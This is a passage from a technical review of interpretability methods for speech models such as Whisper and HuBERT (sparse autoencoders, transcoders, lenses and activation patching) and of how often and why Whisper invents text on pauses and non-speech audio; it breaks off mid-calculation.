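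Features that appear in both HuBERT dictionaries probably reflect something in the model's activations, since the dictionaries shared little besides their training data. Many features appear in only one dictionary, so it is unwise to treat either as a complete inventory of what a layer represents. In Whisper's dictionaries for layers 1, 4 and 7, between 12 and 13 percent of the features are near-copies of another feature in the same dictionary when measured on speech.

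Only 1 to 3 percent of features match between HuBERT and Whisper. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to the models' different training data and objectives, but the comparison is also very sensitive to timing. If both models had a feature for *s* that was active for three frames, but Whisper's began one frame later, the features would share two frames out of four. Their IoU would be 0.5, and they would narrowly fail to match. Both models have features for laughter and for the boundaries of speech, so they may share more concepts than the match rate suggests, but time them differently or divide them into features differently.

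Recurrence also doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the directions a model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data built from known features. The SAEs accounted for 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 9 percent of the true features. On activations from real networks, partly random dictionaries matched trained ones on tests of interpretability, probing and editing. *AudioSAE* compares its best features with randomly chosen ones from the same dictionary, but a random dictionary would be a stronger control.

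### Detecting a property and erasing it

A feature that identifies a property may not be the only one that carries it. To find out how widely the encoders spread a property across features, Aparin and colleagues ranked the features by Fisher score, which is high when the differences between a feature's class averages are large relative to its variation within each class. They then trained a classifier on activations reconstructed from only the top *k* features. In a second test, they removed the top *k* and kept the rest.

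Between 10 and 150 features were enough to recover most of the accuracy in classifying gender or telling clean speech from noisy speech. Five-way classification of accents or emotions took 500 to 3,000. Erasing the information required removing about 2,000 features, which is far more than detection needed in the two-way tasks but similar to the number needed for accent. The accent result fits the idea that an accent consists of many separate cues in vowels, consonants and intonation.

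A classifier can detect an attribute from one informative feature, but erasing the attribute requires removing every feature that reveals it. If twenty features each reveal the speaker's gender, a classifier can still identify it after nineteen are removed.

The researchers repeated the erasure test with recordings of five people saying the names of letters. They removed features from HuBERT's last layer in order of how well they distinguished "A" from the other vowels, and trained a new classifier after each removal. After 1,152 features, or 19 percent of the dictionary, had been removed, the classifier could hardly recognize "A". The other vowels remained recognizable until more than 27 percent of the features had been removed. A great many features must therefore be fairly specific to "A".

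The number also depends heavily on the classifier. With L2 regularization, which discourages large weights, removing 160 to 400 features was enough to erase "A". Aparin and colleagues prefer the larger figure they got without regularization, because regularization may keep a classifier from using information that is still there. But their unregularized classifiers had more features than training examples, which made them numerically unstable. The true number of features that must be removed could be anywhere from 3 to 19 percent of the dictionary, or outside that range with more data.

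In the opposite test, one or two features were enough to recognize a vowel with high accuracy. One or two of HuBERT's own coordinates were also enough, so the SAE did not make the information easier to find, at least for this task.

HuBERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so 1,152 features cannot all point in independent directions. Removing one feature leaves others that point partly the same way. The count therefore measures redundancy in the dictionary as well as in HuBERT. Liu and colleagues made a linear probe misidentify the speaker most of the time by removing only 40 directions, computed from speaker averages. They studied a different model and property, but their result suggests that directions computed for a particular purpose may erase information more efficiently than features from a general dictionary.

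Dictionaries for music show a similar spread. *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026) compared 4,096 features with about 300 tags for categories such as genre, mood and instrument. Several features often contributed to the same tag, even in dictionaries that allowed very few to be active at once. *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to control the spread during training by dividing the features into one group for what a speaker says and another for how they say it. It trains each group on matching tasks and penalizes it for containing the other group's information. This may make the dictionary more useful for editing, but the dictionary is weaker evidence about how the encoder is organized, because the researchers impose the division.

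All these erasure tests measure what a new classifier can detect, not what the speech model does. The evidence that Whisper's own output depends on AudioSAE's features comes from steering. Changing 100 of these features made Whisper treat far fewer noise clips as speech.

### Transcoders and an audit of seven encoders

As Sadov points out, an SAE describes one layer at a time and cannot show how information moves between layers. A transcoder has the same structure, but its target is the output of a later computation instead of its own input. If *x* is the vector at one layer and *y* the vector at the next, it computes

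*ŷ* = *D*σ(*Ex* + *b*) + *c*

and training minimizes ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖². Each feature then has an input side, in the rows of *E*, and an output side, in the columns of *D*. Researchers hope to read these as a rule of the form "if this sound is present, add that direction".

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, a study for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined seven audio encoders with SAEs and transcoders. They measured the transcoders' accuracy by

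R² = 1 − Σ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² / Σ‖*y* − *ȳ*‖²,

where *ȳ* is the average of *y*. A perfect prediction gives 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. The best transcoder reached 0.998, so it missed only 0.2 percent of the variance. Yet a small Whisper encoder had no routes between layers that were specific to a single labelled class. Across all the transitions between layers, the correlation between a transcoder's R² and how specific its features were to one class was only 0.123. Accurate prediction therefore reveals almost nothing about whether anyone can interpret the features.

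Part of the high R² may come from the architecture, because each layer only adds an update to the residual stream. If the update is uncorrelated with the stream and makes up 5 percent of the next layer's variance, a network that copies its input has an R² of 0.95. The missing routes in Whisper also depend on which classes the researchers tested. For example, a feature for the phoneme *m* has a clear meaning but would be active in recordings with many different labels.

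A transcoder can also predict well by a method that the model doesn't use. An example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, has a model that replaces each number in its input with its absolute value. The model treats every position separately, so an accurate description of it has separate features for separate positions. In the training data, however, one input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appears again and again. The transcoder learns a feature of the form

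*p* · ReLU(λ*p*·*x* − *b*),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With λ = 1 and *b* = 2, the feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 on *p* and outputs exactly *p*. On an input with a single 1 it is inactive. One feature now does the work of three, which makes the description sparser, but the model has no special treatment of *p*. Speech has many frequent patterns, such as silence and common words, that might encourage the same shortcut.

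Batra and colleagues also tested how the encoders respond to corrupted audio. The overall direction of the Whisper encoder's vectors stayed stable, but the sparse features that a classifier relied on stopped activating, and the classifier's score fell further than with any other encoder. Similar vectors for clean and noisy speech therefore do not guarantee that the information a task needs has survived.

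The encoders differed greatly in how many features they spread information across. In CLAP-HTSAT, which learns to match sounds with written descriptions, the evidence for a label was concentrated in about eight features on average. The speech encoders used larger sets of features, each with more than one meaning, which agrees with the large numbers of features that Aparin and colleagues had to remove from HuBERT. The difference between encoders may reflect their training tasks. A written description names whole sounds, such as a dog barking or a siren, so a few features per sound are useful for matching, whereas a recognizer has to combine many small acoustic differences to choose a word.

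### Correlations with brain activity

Aparin and colleagues also compared SAE features with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from the scalp. The recordings came from 19 people who each listened to 15 minutes of an audiobook. The researchers used one electrode, Pz, near the back of the head, and 1,000 features from the last layer of each model. They modelled the voltage *r* at time *t* as a weighted sum of a feature's recent activations *s*:

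*r*(*t*) = Σ *w*(τ)*s*(*t* − τ) + ε(*t*),

where the sum runs over time lags τ and ε is whatever the feature does not explain. If *w* is clearly positive at a lag of 200 milliseconds, the voltage tends to rise 200 milliseconds after the feature becomes active.

They chose each feature's most positive and most negative lags on six minutes of the data and tested them on the other nine. With 1,000 features and two tests for each, about 100 tests per model would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, so they corrected for multiple tests. Roughly 10 of Whisper's features (1 percent) and 15 of HuBERT's (1.5 percent) still had a significant correlation. Many of these were active mainly on particular vowels.

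The correction makes it unlikely that all these correlations are noise. But such a strict correction would miss weak effects in nine minutes of data from one electrode, so features outside these small percentages may still be related to brain activity.

Aparin and colleagues conclude that at least some features are well aligned with brain activity. This describes the correlations reasonably well, but it does not mean that the brain and the encoder process speech in the same way. EEG follows changes in the loudness of speech, and vowels are usually louder than the consonants around them, so a vowel feature could correlate with the voltage for that reason alone. Some of the correlations occur at a lag of almost zero, which is too fast for a response to the sound. The researchers point out that both encoders can use later audio, so a feature may be active at the end of a word that the brain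 began responding to earlier.

A stronger test would include the simpler explanations in the same model and check whether the features still improve its predictions. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) does this for written language by including surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, alongside SAE features. For audio encoders, the obvious explanations to include are loudness and vowel timing.

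## Decoding a recognizer's intermediate layers and testing where context enters

A lens decodes a layer's activations into words without first labeling neurons or dictionary features. Researchers can apply it at every layer to see how the transcript develops.

### The logit lens and the saturation layer

To choose a token, Whisper's decoder multiplies its final vector by an output matrix *E*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same multiplication at an earlier layer:

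*z*ₗ = *E r*ₗ,

where *r*ₗ is the normalized residual stream after layer *l*. The token with the highest score in *z*ₗ is the one the decoder would write if it stopped there.

*Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) defines the saturation layer as the earliest layer from which the top token no longer changes. If a six-layer decoder's top tokens are "the", "race", "rice", "race", "rice" and "rice", the saturation layer is 5, because "race" replaces "rice" at layer 4. Glazer and colleagues describe the same rule in words, but their formula omits the condition that the token stay the same in later layers, so it would give layer 3. If they used the formula as written, their saturation layers are too early.

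They applied the lens to Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2-Audio on 600 recordings, 100 each in English, French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Italian. In both models, the token the decoder eventually chose had a low probability until about layer 20. Its probability then rose sharply and was high in the last three layers. This pattern was similar across all six languages in Whisper, but Qwen2-Audio gave the chosen token a much higher probability in earlier layers for English and Chinese than for the other four.

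Qwen2-Audio generally gave the chosen token a higher probability than Whisper did, but Whisper tended to reach its saturation layer earlier. Both can be true because saturation depends only on the token's rank. A token can rank first with a probability of 0.1 if every other token has less, or second with a probability of 0.3 if another token has more.

The decoder may have identified a word before layer 20 even if the logit lens gives that word a low probability there. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the logit lens assumes that an intermediate activation is already in the format the output layer expects. A decoder could identify "rice" at layer 12 but not convert it to that format until layer 25. The lens can also assign a high probability to a token when the decoder has made no decision. At layer 1, Whisper's top token has a probability of about 1, which then falls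 almost to zero. Whisper uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into tokens, so the lens may be returning the token that the decoder has just written.

In 5,000 audiobook clips transcribed by a large Whisper model, Lioubashevski and colleagues also found that the first-ranked token tends to settle before the second, and the second before the third. They suggest that the decoder works through a series of tasks, choosing one token and then moving on to the next. But GPT-2, a text model, also settles its top tokens in order when its weights are random, so the order may come largely from the architecture and is weak evidence that Whisper has learned anything about ranking words.

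### Candidates that sound alike

Glazer and colleagues also compared the chosen token with the top five candidates at each layer. They measured acoustic distance by phoneme error rate, the share of phonemes that differ, but counted a swap between two phonemes of the same family, such as two vowels, as half an error. "Rice" and "race" have three phonemes each and differ only in the vowel, so their distance is 0.17 instead of 0.33.

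The candidates became noticeably closer in sound to the chosen token around layer 25, near the point where the choice settled. Whisper's candidates were closer in sound than Qwen2-Audio's in every layer. In most layers they were also closer in meaning, which is surprising because Qwen2-Audio contains a large language model.

The drop in average phonetic distance may mean that the decoder first narrows the choice to words that fit the audio and then picks one. But part of the drop may be automatic, because if the five candidates include the chosen token itself, its distance of zero lowers the average as soon as it enters the list. Variants with and without a capital letter would lower it further, since they sound the same, and would also raise the similarity in meaning. Many tokens are only fragments of words, and the researchers had to guess each fragment's language before converting it to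 phonemes.

The lens can also pick up words that the decoder has not reached yet. The token after the current one starts to appear among the top ten candidates around layer 21 in Qwen2-Audio, but only around layer 29 in Whisper. This need not be text prediction, because both decoders have access to the whole recording and could get the next word from the sound.

### Using the decoder to read the encoder

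Lioubashevski and colleagues did not apply the logit lens to Whisper's encoder, whose vectors describe frames of sound and never pass through the output matrix. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, used the entire decoder as the lens instead. They stopped the encoder at layer *i*, applied its final normalization *f*, and gave the result to the decoder:

DecoderLens(*x*, *i*) = Dec(*f*(Encᵢ(*x*))).

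The test used Whisper models with 6, 12 and 24 encoder layers and 100 sentences in each of nine languages. In the 24-layer model, layers 1 to 7 produced no text for an English sentence about turning off gadgets "that are not in use". Layer 9 produced "tornado", and layer 13 produced a long, repetitive, unrelated sentence. From layer 15 the transcript was correct except for "not news" in place of "not in use", which layer 21 corrected. Most other examples followed a similar pattern.

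Glazer and colleagues call the same operation the encoder lens and credit it to a method for text-to-image models. They applied it to 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. Whisper large-v3 gave the following outputs:

| Encoder layers | Typical output |
|---|---|
| 0–22 | Nothing, or isolated punctuation |
| 20–27 | Sometimes a grammatical sentence that starts like the recording and then departs from it |
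| 27–30 | Repetition loops, in about 60 percent of samples |
| 31–32 | The correct transcript |

Decoding Whisper's layer 26 on a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose" produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Glazer and colleagues suggest that at this depth Whisper may act like a language model only loosely tied to the audio. A Chinese recording that contains "one two" as part of a phrase meaning first- and second-tier fits this well. Its layer 30 transcript has the right opening words and then counts from one to eight.

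Other outputs contain more of the recording than this description implies. In one English clip, the speaker says they would "like to see what this lovely furniture looks like" without the dust. Decoding layer 26 gave "I'd like to see what this looks like", which omits the clip's opening words but recovers the basic wording of a later clause.

Qwen2-Audio produced accurate transcripts from the last five encoder layers. From earlier layers, it often produced stock phrases regardless of the recording. Glazer and colleagues report that "Kids are talking by the door" appeared in the output from at least one layer for 390 of the 400 files. They think Qwen2-Audio may have memorized the sentence in training from RAVDESS, a collection of acted emotional speech. The sentence is evidently common, but the exact share of files is uncertain because the highest counts for English, Spanish and Chinese (89,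 95 and 263) add up to 447, more than the total of 400 files.

### Outputs from unfamiliar input

These outputs depend on the decoder as well as the layer. The decoder is trained only on the encoder's final output, so a vector from layer 15 may be unlike any input it has learned to process. Langedijk and colleagues call this a main limitation of their method and suspect that it causes the empty and invented transcripts from early layers. In a separate experiment, they gave random noise to the decoder of a small model trained on logic problems, and it still produced answers in the correct format. A well-formed sentence from the decoder is therefore not evidence that the layer encodes that sentence.

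The same applies to Qwen2-Audio's stock sentence, which is probably what the language model writes when it cannot use its audio input. In one Spanish example, the sentence appears even at layer 0, before any transformer block has processed the sound. Repetition loops also look like a decoder failure, since interventions on Whisper's normal transcripts trace many of them to the decoder's cross-attention.

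An empty transcript doesn't show that a layer lacks information, either. Glazer and colleagues trained an accent probe on encoder layer 5 that scored 59.5 percent, well above chance, although the encoder lens usually produces nothing at that depth. Results across layers can also depend on the decoding method. *Behind the Scenes* (2025) projects Whisper's encoder layers into the output space of an emotion-recognition task. For the unmodified encoder, this projection comes closest to the final output near layer 27, about where the encoder lens's transcripts start to loop.

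From layer 15 of the medium model, the decoder produces a correct sentence about gadgets. It could hardly guess the whole sentence, so that layer must contain most of the words in a form the decoder can use. With the large model, the output becomes readable only in the last two layers. A better recognizer seems unlikely to identify words so much later, so its intermediate layers may use a format further from the final layer's. To test this, researchers could train a small linear map from each layer to the final layer's format, as Langedijk and colleagues suggest, and then apply the decoder. If layer 20 then produced correct transcripts on new recordings, the difference in format would explain the earlier empty output.

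### The "white lice" experiment

When a speaker says an unexpected word, the sound and the context can point a recognizer to different words. Researchers often assume that the encoder handles the sound and the decoder supplies expectations from context. Glazer and colleagues tested this with 700 synthetic sentences, each containing an unexpected word that sounds like a more likely one, such as "lice" instead of "rice" after "white". Whisper wrote the more likely word in 153 sentences (22 percent) and Qwen2-Audio in 251 (36 percent).

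They then reran each error while patching one component at a time with its activation on white noise:

*ã* = (1 − α)*a*ₒ + α*a*ₙ.

Here *a*ₒ is the component's activation on the sentence, *a*ₙ is its activation on the noise, and α sets the strength. If *a*ₒ = (4, 2) and *a*ₙ = (0, 1), then α = 0.5 gives (2, 1.5), an equal blend, and α = 1 gives the noise activation. The formula allows any positive α, but α = 2 gives (−4, 0), which goes past the noise activation and may be unlike anything the model normally produces.

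An error counted as restored if patching made the model write the word that was actually spoken.

| Errors restored | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| By any component | 136 of 153 (88.9%) | 176 of 251 (70.1%) |
| Through the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Through the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

Most errors could be restored through either the encoder or the decoder. If the first row counts every error restored through the encoder, the decoder or both, then 120 of Whisper's errors could be restored through either one, 10 only through the encoder and 6 only through the decoder. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder contains contextual and semantic expectations and call the result "direct evidence that semantic influence originates in the encoder".

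### Whether the expectations sit in the encoder

The result doesn't support that strong a conclusion, because changing the encoder can correct an error that arises entirely in the decoder. Suppose the decoder's knowledge of English favors "rice" by 2 points, while the encoder's purely acoustic evidence favors "lice" by 1.8. The decoder outputs "rice". A patch that strengthens the acoustic evidence by 0.3 points changes the output to "lice", even though the encoder contained no bias toward "rice" for the patch to remove. The decoder gets all its information about the sound from the encoder, so we would expect some changes to the encoder to change the word.

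Trying many patches on each error makes the high restoration rates harder to interpret. Whisper's encoder has 64 attention and feedforward sublayers and 640 attention heads, and researchers can patch each with several values of α. Glazer and colleagues do not report how many combinations they tried on each error. If each patch had a 3 percent chance of restoring the word, and the chances were independent, at least one of 64 patches would work for 86 percent of errors (1 − 0.97⁶⁴), almost exactly the rate reported for the encoder. Real patches are not independent, but many weak and unspecific effects can still produce a high restoration rate.

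As one control, researchers could apply the same patches to the 547 sentences that Whisper transcribed correctly and count how often the patches introduce an error. As another, they could select the most effective component on half of the errors and test it on the other half. A component that repeatedly restored the spoken word without damaging correct transcripts would be much better evidence of a specific mechanism.

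Even such a component might only affect how strongly the encoder represents the sound. A more direct test would be to splice the same recording of "lice" into a neutral sentence, save the encoder's frames for that word, and patch them into the run on "white lice". The sound of the word and the decoder's preceding text would stay the same. If Whisper then wrote "lice", the context must have altered the encoder's original frames in a way that favored "rice".

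### French words that sound the same

An earlier study used French homophones to test where context enters. The singular *livre* ("book") and the plural *livres* sound identical, so a recognizer has to use another word, such as *les* ("the", plural), to choose the spelling. For *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 recordings with this kind of ambiguity that all their models had transcribed correctly. The models included the base, small and medium versions of Whisper and two encoders trained to transcribe French without a separate decoder.

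Silencing the cue word in the audio hardly changed Whisper's confidence in the correct spelling, as long as the decoder still had the cue in its text. When the researchers left the audio intact but replaced the cue in the text with an unknown token, confidence fell significantly. So any information about the plural from the encoder was not enough to make up for the missing text. The models without a decoder had no text to use, and silencing the cue in the audio significantly reduced their confidence.

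This favors the usual division of labor between encoder and decoder, though with reservations. An unknown token in the middle of a sentence is unusual input and might lower confidence in any word. In layers 19 to 21 and 23 to 24, the medium model's encoder also mixed in somewhat more of the cue than an untrained encoder did, and a probe for singular and plural improved sharply at layer 20. The gap between encoder and decoder on this probe shrank in larger models, so large-v3, which Glazer and colleagues studied, may do more of this work in its encoder.

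Context can also affect an encoder without determining the transcript. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) examined "up" after verbs, as in "pick up". The predictability of "up" affected every layer of Whisper's encoder, though the effect varied more across the encoder's layers than across the decoder's. Speakers tend to shorten predictable words, so such studies have to separate the effects of the model's predictions from those of pronunciation.

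### Categories of meaning in Whisper's encoder

Glazer and colleagues offer a second argument that the encoder represents meaning. They synthesized spoken words from categories such as fruits, clothing and countries, and trained linear probes to distinguish pairs of categories. Accuracy rose with depth and averaged 85.6 percent over 66 pairs at the last encoder layer, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some pairs were already easy to separate around layers 18 to 21.

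The paper's details are inconsistent. The appendix lists 11 categories, which can form only 55 pairs, and reports that the researchers tested 47. It describes vectors of 768 numbers, but large-v3 has 1,280 per frame. For countries and clothing, it gives an accuracy of 100 percent, while the main text gives 96.7. The published conference version omits the figure of 66 pairs but keeps the 85.6 percent average. Many of the reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 30 words, where one mistake would lower accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

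A bigger problem is that words in a category often share sounds. Many country names end in "-ia" or "-land", and many professions end in "-er". A probe could learn these endings and use them to classify new words without any information about meaning. Countries had the highest average accuracy of the categories listed, at 91.2 percent, while clothing, whose names have no such common ending, had 72.6 percent. Academic subjects reached only 73.0 percent despite "-ology" and "-ics", so endings cannot fully explain the results. Word length may also contribute, because the probes average a clip's frames and longer words fill more of them.

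Researchers could measure how much the sounds contribute by training the same probes on phoneme counts, or by testing them on invented words such as "Belovia". A probe that confidently classified it as a country would be relying at least partly on sound. Because the probes use isolated words, even finding a clear representation of meaning would not show that the encoder expects "rice" after "white".

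## When and how often recognizers invent text

Speech recognizers can write words, and sometimes whole sentences, that correspond to nothing in the recording. Speech researchers call such text a hallucination if it is fluent. When Whisper writes "rice" for "lice", the error is of a different kind, because the transcript corresponds to a word that somebody said. Published counts of hallucinations, however, often include other errors.

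### Four kinds of failure

Text that a recognizer invents within real speech doesn't sound like anything the speaker said, unlike ordinary misrecognitions such as "this guy" for "the sky". In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) describe a speaker who said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed roughly these words and then added a sentence about softened butter in a large mixing bowl.

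Recognizers also write text for audio that contains no speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, list the transcripts "thank you" for a jackhammer and "i'm the best" for a rooster. In a repetition loop, the recognizer repeats the same few words. Both failures can occur together, as when Whisper writes "dog, dog, dog, dog" for a barking dog.

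Researchers disagree about which of these failures are hallucinations. Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, treat loops, which they call oscillations, as a separate kind of error. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) also excludes loops, but Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, include them. Misrecognition can also be hard to separate from hallucination. *Lost in Transcription* counts a large change of meaning as a hallucination but not a swap between similar-sounding words, and writing "rice" for "lice" arguably fits both descriptions.

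Word error rate does not show how often a recognizer invents text, because it counts an invented word the same as a misheard one. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a reader can easily guess that "orchestra violence" means "orchestra violins", but has no way to spot a plausible sentence that nobody said. The rate is also undefined for non-speech audio, because the reference transcript has no words to divide by. Researchers instead count the clips that produce invented text.

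### Invented sentences in recorded interviews

Koenecke and colleagues studied interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. A program picked out segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. The researchers checked these by hand and found invented text in at least one transcript for 187 segments, or 1.4 percent of the total. Of the 26,280 individual transcripts, 312 (1.2 percent) contained invented text.

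Of the 312 transcripts, 38 percent contained something the researchers considered harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19 percent; made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13 percent; and false authority, such as a web address or thanks to viewers, in 8 percent. The true rate of invention is probably higher than 1.4 percent, because the method misses any text that Whisper invented identically both times.

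Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent of those from the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspect pauses are the reason. On average, 41 percent of a segment contained no voice for speakers with aphasia, compared with 15 percent for the control group. Within each group, however, the non-vocal share was only slightly larger in segments with invented text than in the others (42.4 against 40.6 percent for speakers with aphasia, 16.2 against 15.4 percent for the control group).

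In the researchers' regression, a larger non-vocal share and more words both raised the odds of invented text. Speakers with aphasia pause more but say fewer words per segment, 12 instead of 16. With the fitted coefficients, these differences together raise the log-odds by only about 0.02 (0.951 × 0.26 − 0.056 × 4). The regression supports a link between pauses and invented text but leaves most of the gap between the two groups unexplained.

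In December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments, a drop that Koenecke and colleagues attribute to an update in late November. Chance can explain only a small part of the drop, because 125 of the segments had failed in both earlier runs. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented nothing comparable on the same segments, but the comparison favors them because the researchers had selected segments on which Whisper failed.

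### Later measurements on real recordings

*CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports that a modified Whisper did better on the same interviews, producing no harmful hallucinations but looping in 10 recordings. In an Associated Press report (Fortune, 2024), more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described invented text in Whisper's transcripts. These accounts confirm that the problem occurs in practice but don't give a rate.

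Zolkepli (2026, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*) searched several speech and sound collections for clips on which Whisper large-v3 failed. A clip counted as a failure if its transcript repeated a token at least six times in a row, or contained words where a separate voice detector found no speech. The failure rate was 54.70 percent on AudioSet, a collection of YouTube sounds, 2.94 percent on recorded meetings, and 0.01 percent on carefully selected read speech. It was only 0.41 percent on GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube, along with podcasts, but whose creators cut the recordings to the speech. A test on an ordinary speech corpus can therefore make the problem look negligible. These rates can't be compared with the 1.4 percent from the interviews, because Zolkepli's search would not find an invented sentence added to real speech.

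Some models loop much more than others. Zolkepli built 1,440 clips in which a short unit of sound repeats a known number of times. At the 95th percentile, large-v3 wrote the right number of repeats, whereas the turbo version wrote 18.3 times too many. On ordinary speech in 58 languages, turbo looped on 4.7 percent of clips and large-v3 on 0.9 percent. Turbo's much shorter decoder may therefore have reduced stability more than the small loss in average quality suggests.

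### What Whisper writes for sounds without speech

Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of non-speech audio, including everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence. They had removed music and every file whose labels mentioned speech or singing. Whisper produced letters or numbers for 40.3 percent of the files, and 9.1 percent of these transcripts contained loops of repeated text.

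Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up 35 percent of the hallucinations, and the ten most common texts made up half. Others included "so", "oh my god", "i'm not sure what i'm doing here" and "subtitles by the amara org community". But about a third of the hallucinated transcripts occurred only once, so a list of known phrases cannot catch every hallucination.

The researchers then cut or extended 200 of the sounds to fixed lengths:

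| Clip length | Clips with text | Share of these texts among the 30 most common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 84.2% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 47.1% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 84.6% |

Very short and very long clips produced the most text, mostly stock phrases. Changing a sound's length usually changed the text, so the kind of sound alone doesn't determine the phrase. The low rate at 10 seconds may be particular to these 200 sounds or to the way the researchers edited them. In a larger test on 8,272 ten-second AudioSet clips, Whisper wrote text for 31 to 49 percent, depending on the category of sound.

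Non-speech audio can also cause errors in the transcript of speech next to it. Barański and colleagues took 80 spoken recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added sounds before the speech, after it, or on both sides. They counted loops and phrases from a list of known hallucinations, and found a rate of 0.3 percent with one-second sounds, 11.9 percent with 10-second sounds and 44.5 percent with 30-second sounds. The rate rose noticeably once a file exceeded 30 seconds, the length of one Whisper segment. Whisper then has to process another segment, which may contain no speech. The researchers say the position of the sound also matters, but they do not give separate rates for sounds before and after the speech.

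Beam size is the number of candidate transcripts the decoder keeps while it writes. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised the hallucination rate on these files from 19.5 to 28.2 percent. Multiplying these rates by the reported shares of each type shows that loops stayed at about 15 percent of files, while listed phrases rose from about 5 to 15 percent. A wider search may help the decoder find a short, common phrase with a high overall probability, though the experiment did not test this.

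### The training-data account

The usual explanation for the stock phrases is that Whisper learned them from captions that did not match the sound. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, argue that silence, noise or music in Whisper's internet training data may be paired with arbitrary text. For example, if many videos end with a subtitler's credit over music, a model trained to predict their captions will learn to produce such credits when given music.

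The phrases themselves are the best evidence that the invented text comes from captions. People rarely say "subtitles by the Amara.org community" aloud, but it would be natural in a caption file. Zolkepli notes that the phrases vary by language, including a Russian "to be continued" and a Malay "thank you for watching", as one would expect if each language's captions had their own conventions.

Radford and colleagues' inspection of the training data provides some support for this account. In sources on which an early model made many errors, they found many transcripts that covered only part of the audio or were misaligned with it. They removed the poor sources they identified, and they kept some segments without speech to teach Whisper the no-speech token. The account therefore holds only if enough mismatched captions survived the filtering to outweigh these correct examples.

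Koenecke and colleagues also cite reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for training GPT-4. This is weak evidence about Whisper's own training data, because the reports concern how OpenAI used Whisper's output.

Changing the training data can change how often a recognizer invents text. Whisper turbo wrote words for 80.7 percent of 1,168 non-speech clips, while a Malay version whose further training included non-speech audio did so for 9.3 percent. But such training might reduce invented text whatever originally caused it. Zolkepli found that the Malay version also left out much real speech.

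Mismatched captions explain invented credits better than they explain an invented "so" or "the". Zolkepli proposes a broader explanation: when the audio provides little evidence, the decoder falls back on text that is likely regardless of the audio. The two explanations are compatible, because the training transcripts determine which text the decoder assigns high probability. OpenAI could test the caption explanation directly by counting how often each phrase accompanies non-speech audio in the training data, or by training a second model without the mismatched segments.

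### A recognizer without a generative decoder

If recognizers invent text because their decoders can continue text, a recognizer without such a decoder should invent less. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is one way to build such a recognizer. An output layer predicts a character, a piece of a word or a "blank" for each encoder frame. Software then merges repeats and deletes blanks, so the sequence *r, r, blank, i, c, c, e* becomes "rice". The predictions don't depend on the text already written, and the output layer can predict a blank for a frame without speech.

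In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) compared Whisper large-v3 with a CTC recognizer, Conformer-CTC-Large, on UrbanSound8K. The dataset has 8,732 clips of city sounds such as air conditioners and street music, each up to four seconds long. Whisper produced text for 99.97 percent of the clips and the CTC model for 13.52 percent. Whisper wrote "so" for 55.2 percent of the clips, and only 8.5 percent of its hallucinations were longer than five tokens.

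The difference is consistent with a major role for the decoder, but the two models' encoders and training data also differ and could contribute. The count also includes punctuation-only transcripts, which disadvantages a model that writes punctuation. A fairer test would train a CTC output layer and a generative decoder on the same encoder and data. Experiments that switch off individual attention heads in Whisper's decoder examine the decoder's role more directly. The CTC model's 13.52 percent also shows that a recognizer can write text for noise without a generative decoder.

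### One clip under three counting rules

Aparin and colleagues report a rate of 95.98 percent for the same Whisper model on the same dataset, and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report 76.08 percent. They use different rules for what counts as a hallucination, based on different parts of Whisper's own test for silence. In symbols, that test discards a segment's text only if

*p* > 0.6 and *ℓ* < −1, where *ℓ* = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(tokenᵢ).

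Here *p* is the no-speech probability and *ℓ* is the average log-probability of the *n* tokens in the transcript. Suppose Whisper transcribes the sound of a jackhammer as "thank you", with a no-speech probability of 0.7 and token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The average log-probability is (−0.69 − 0.22)/2, or about −0.46.

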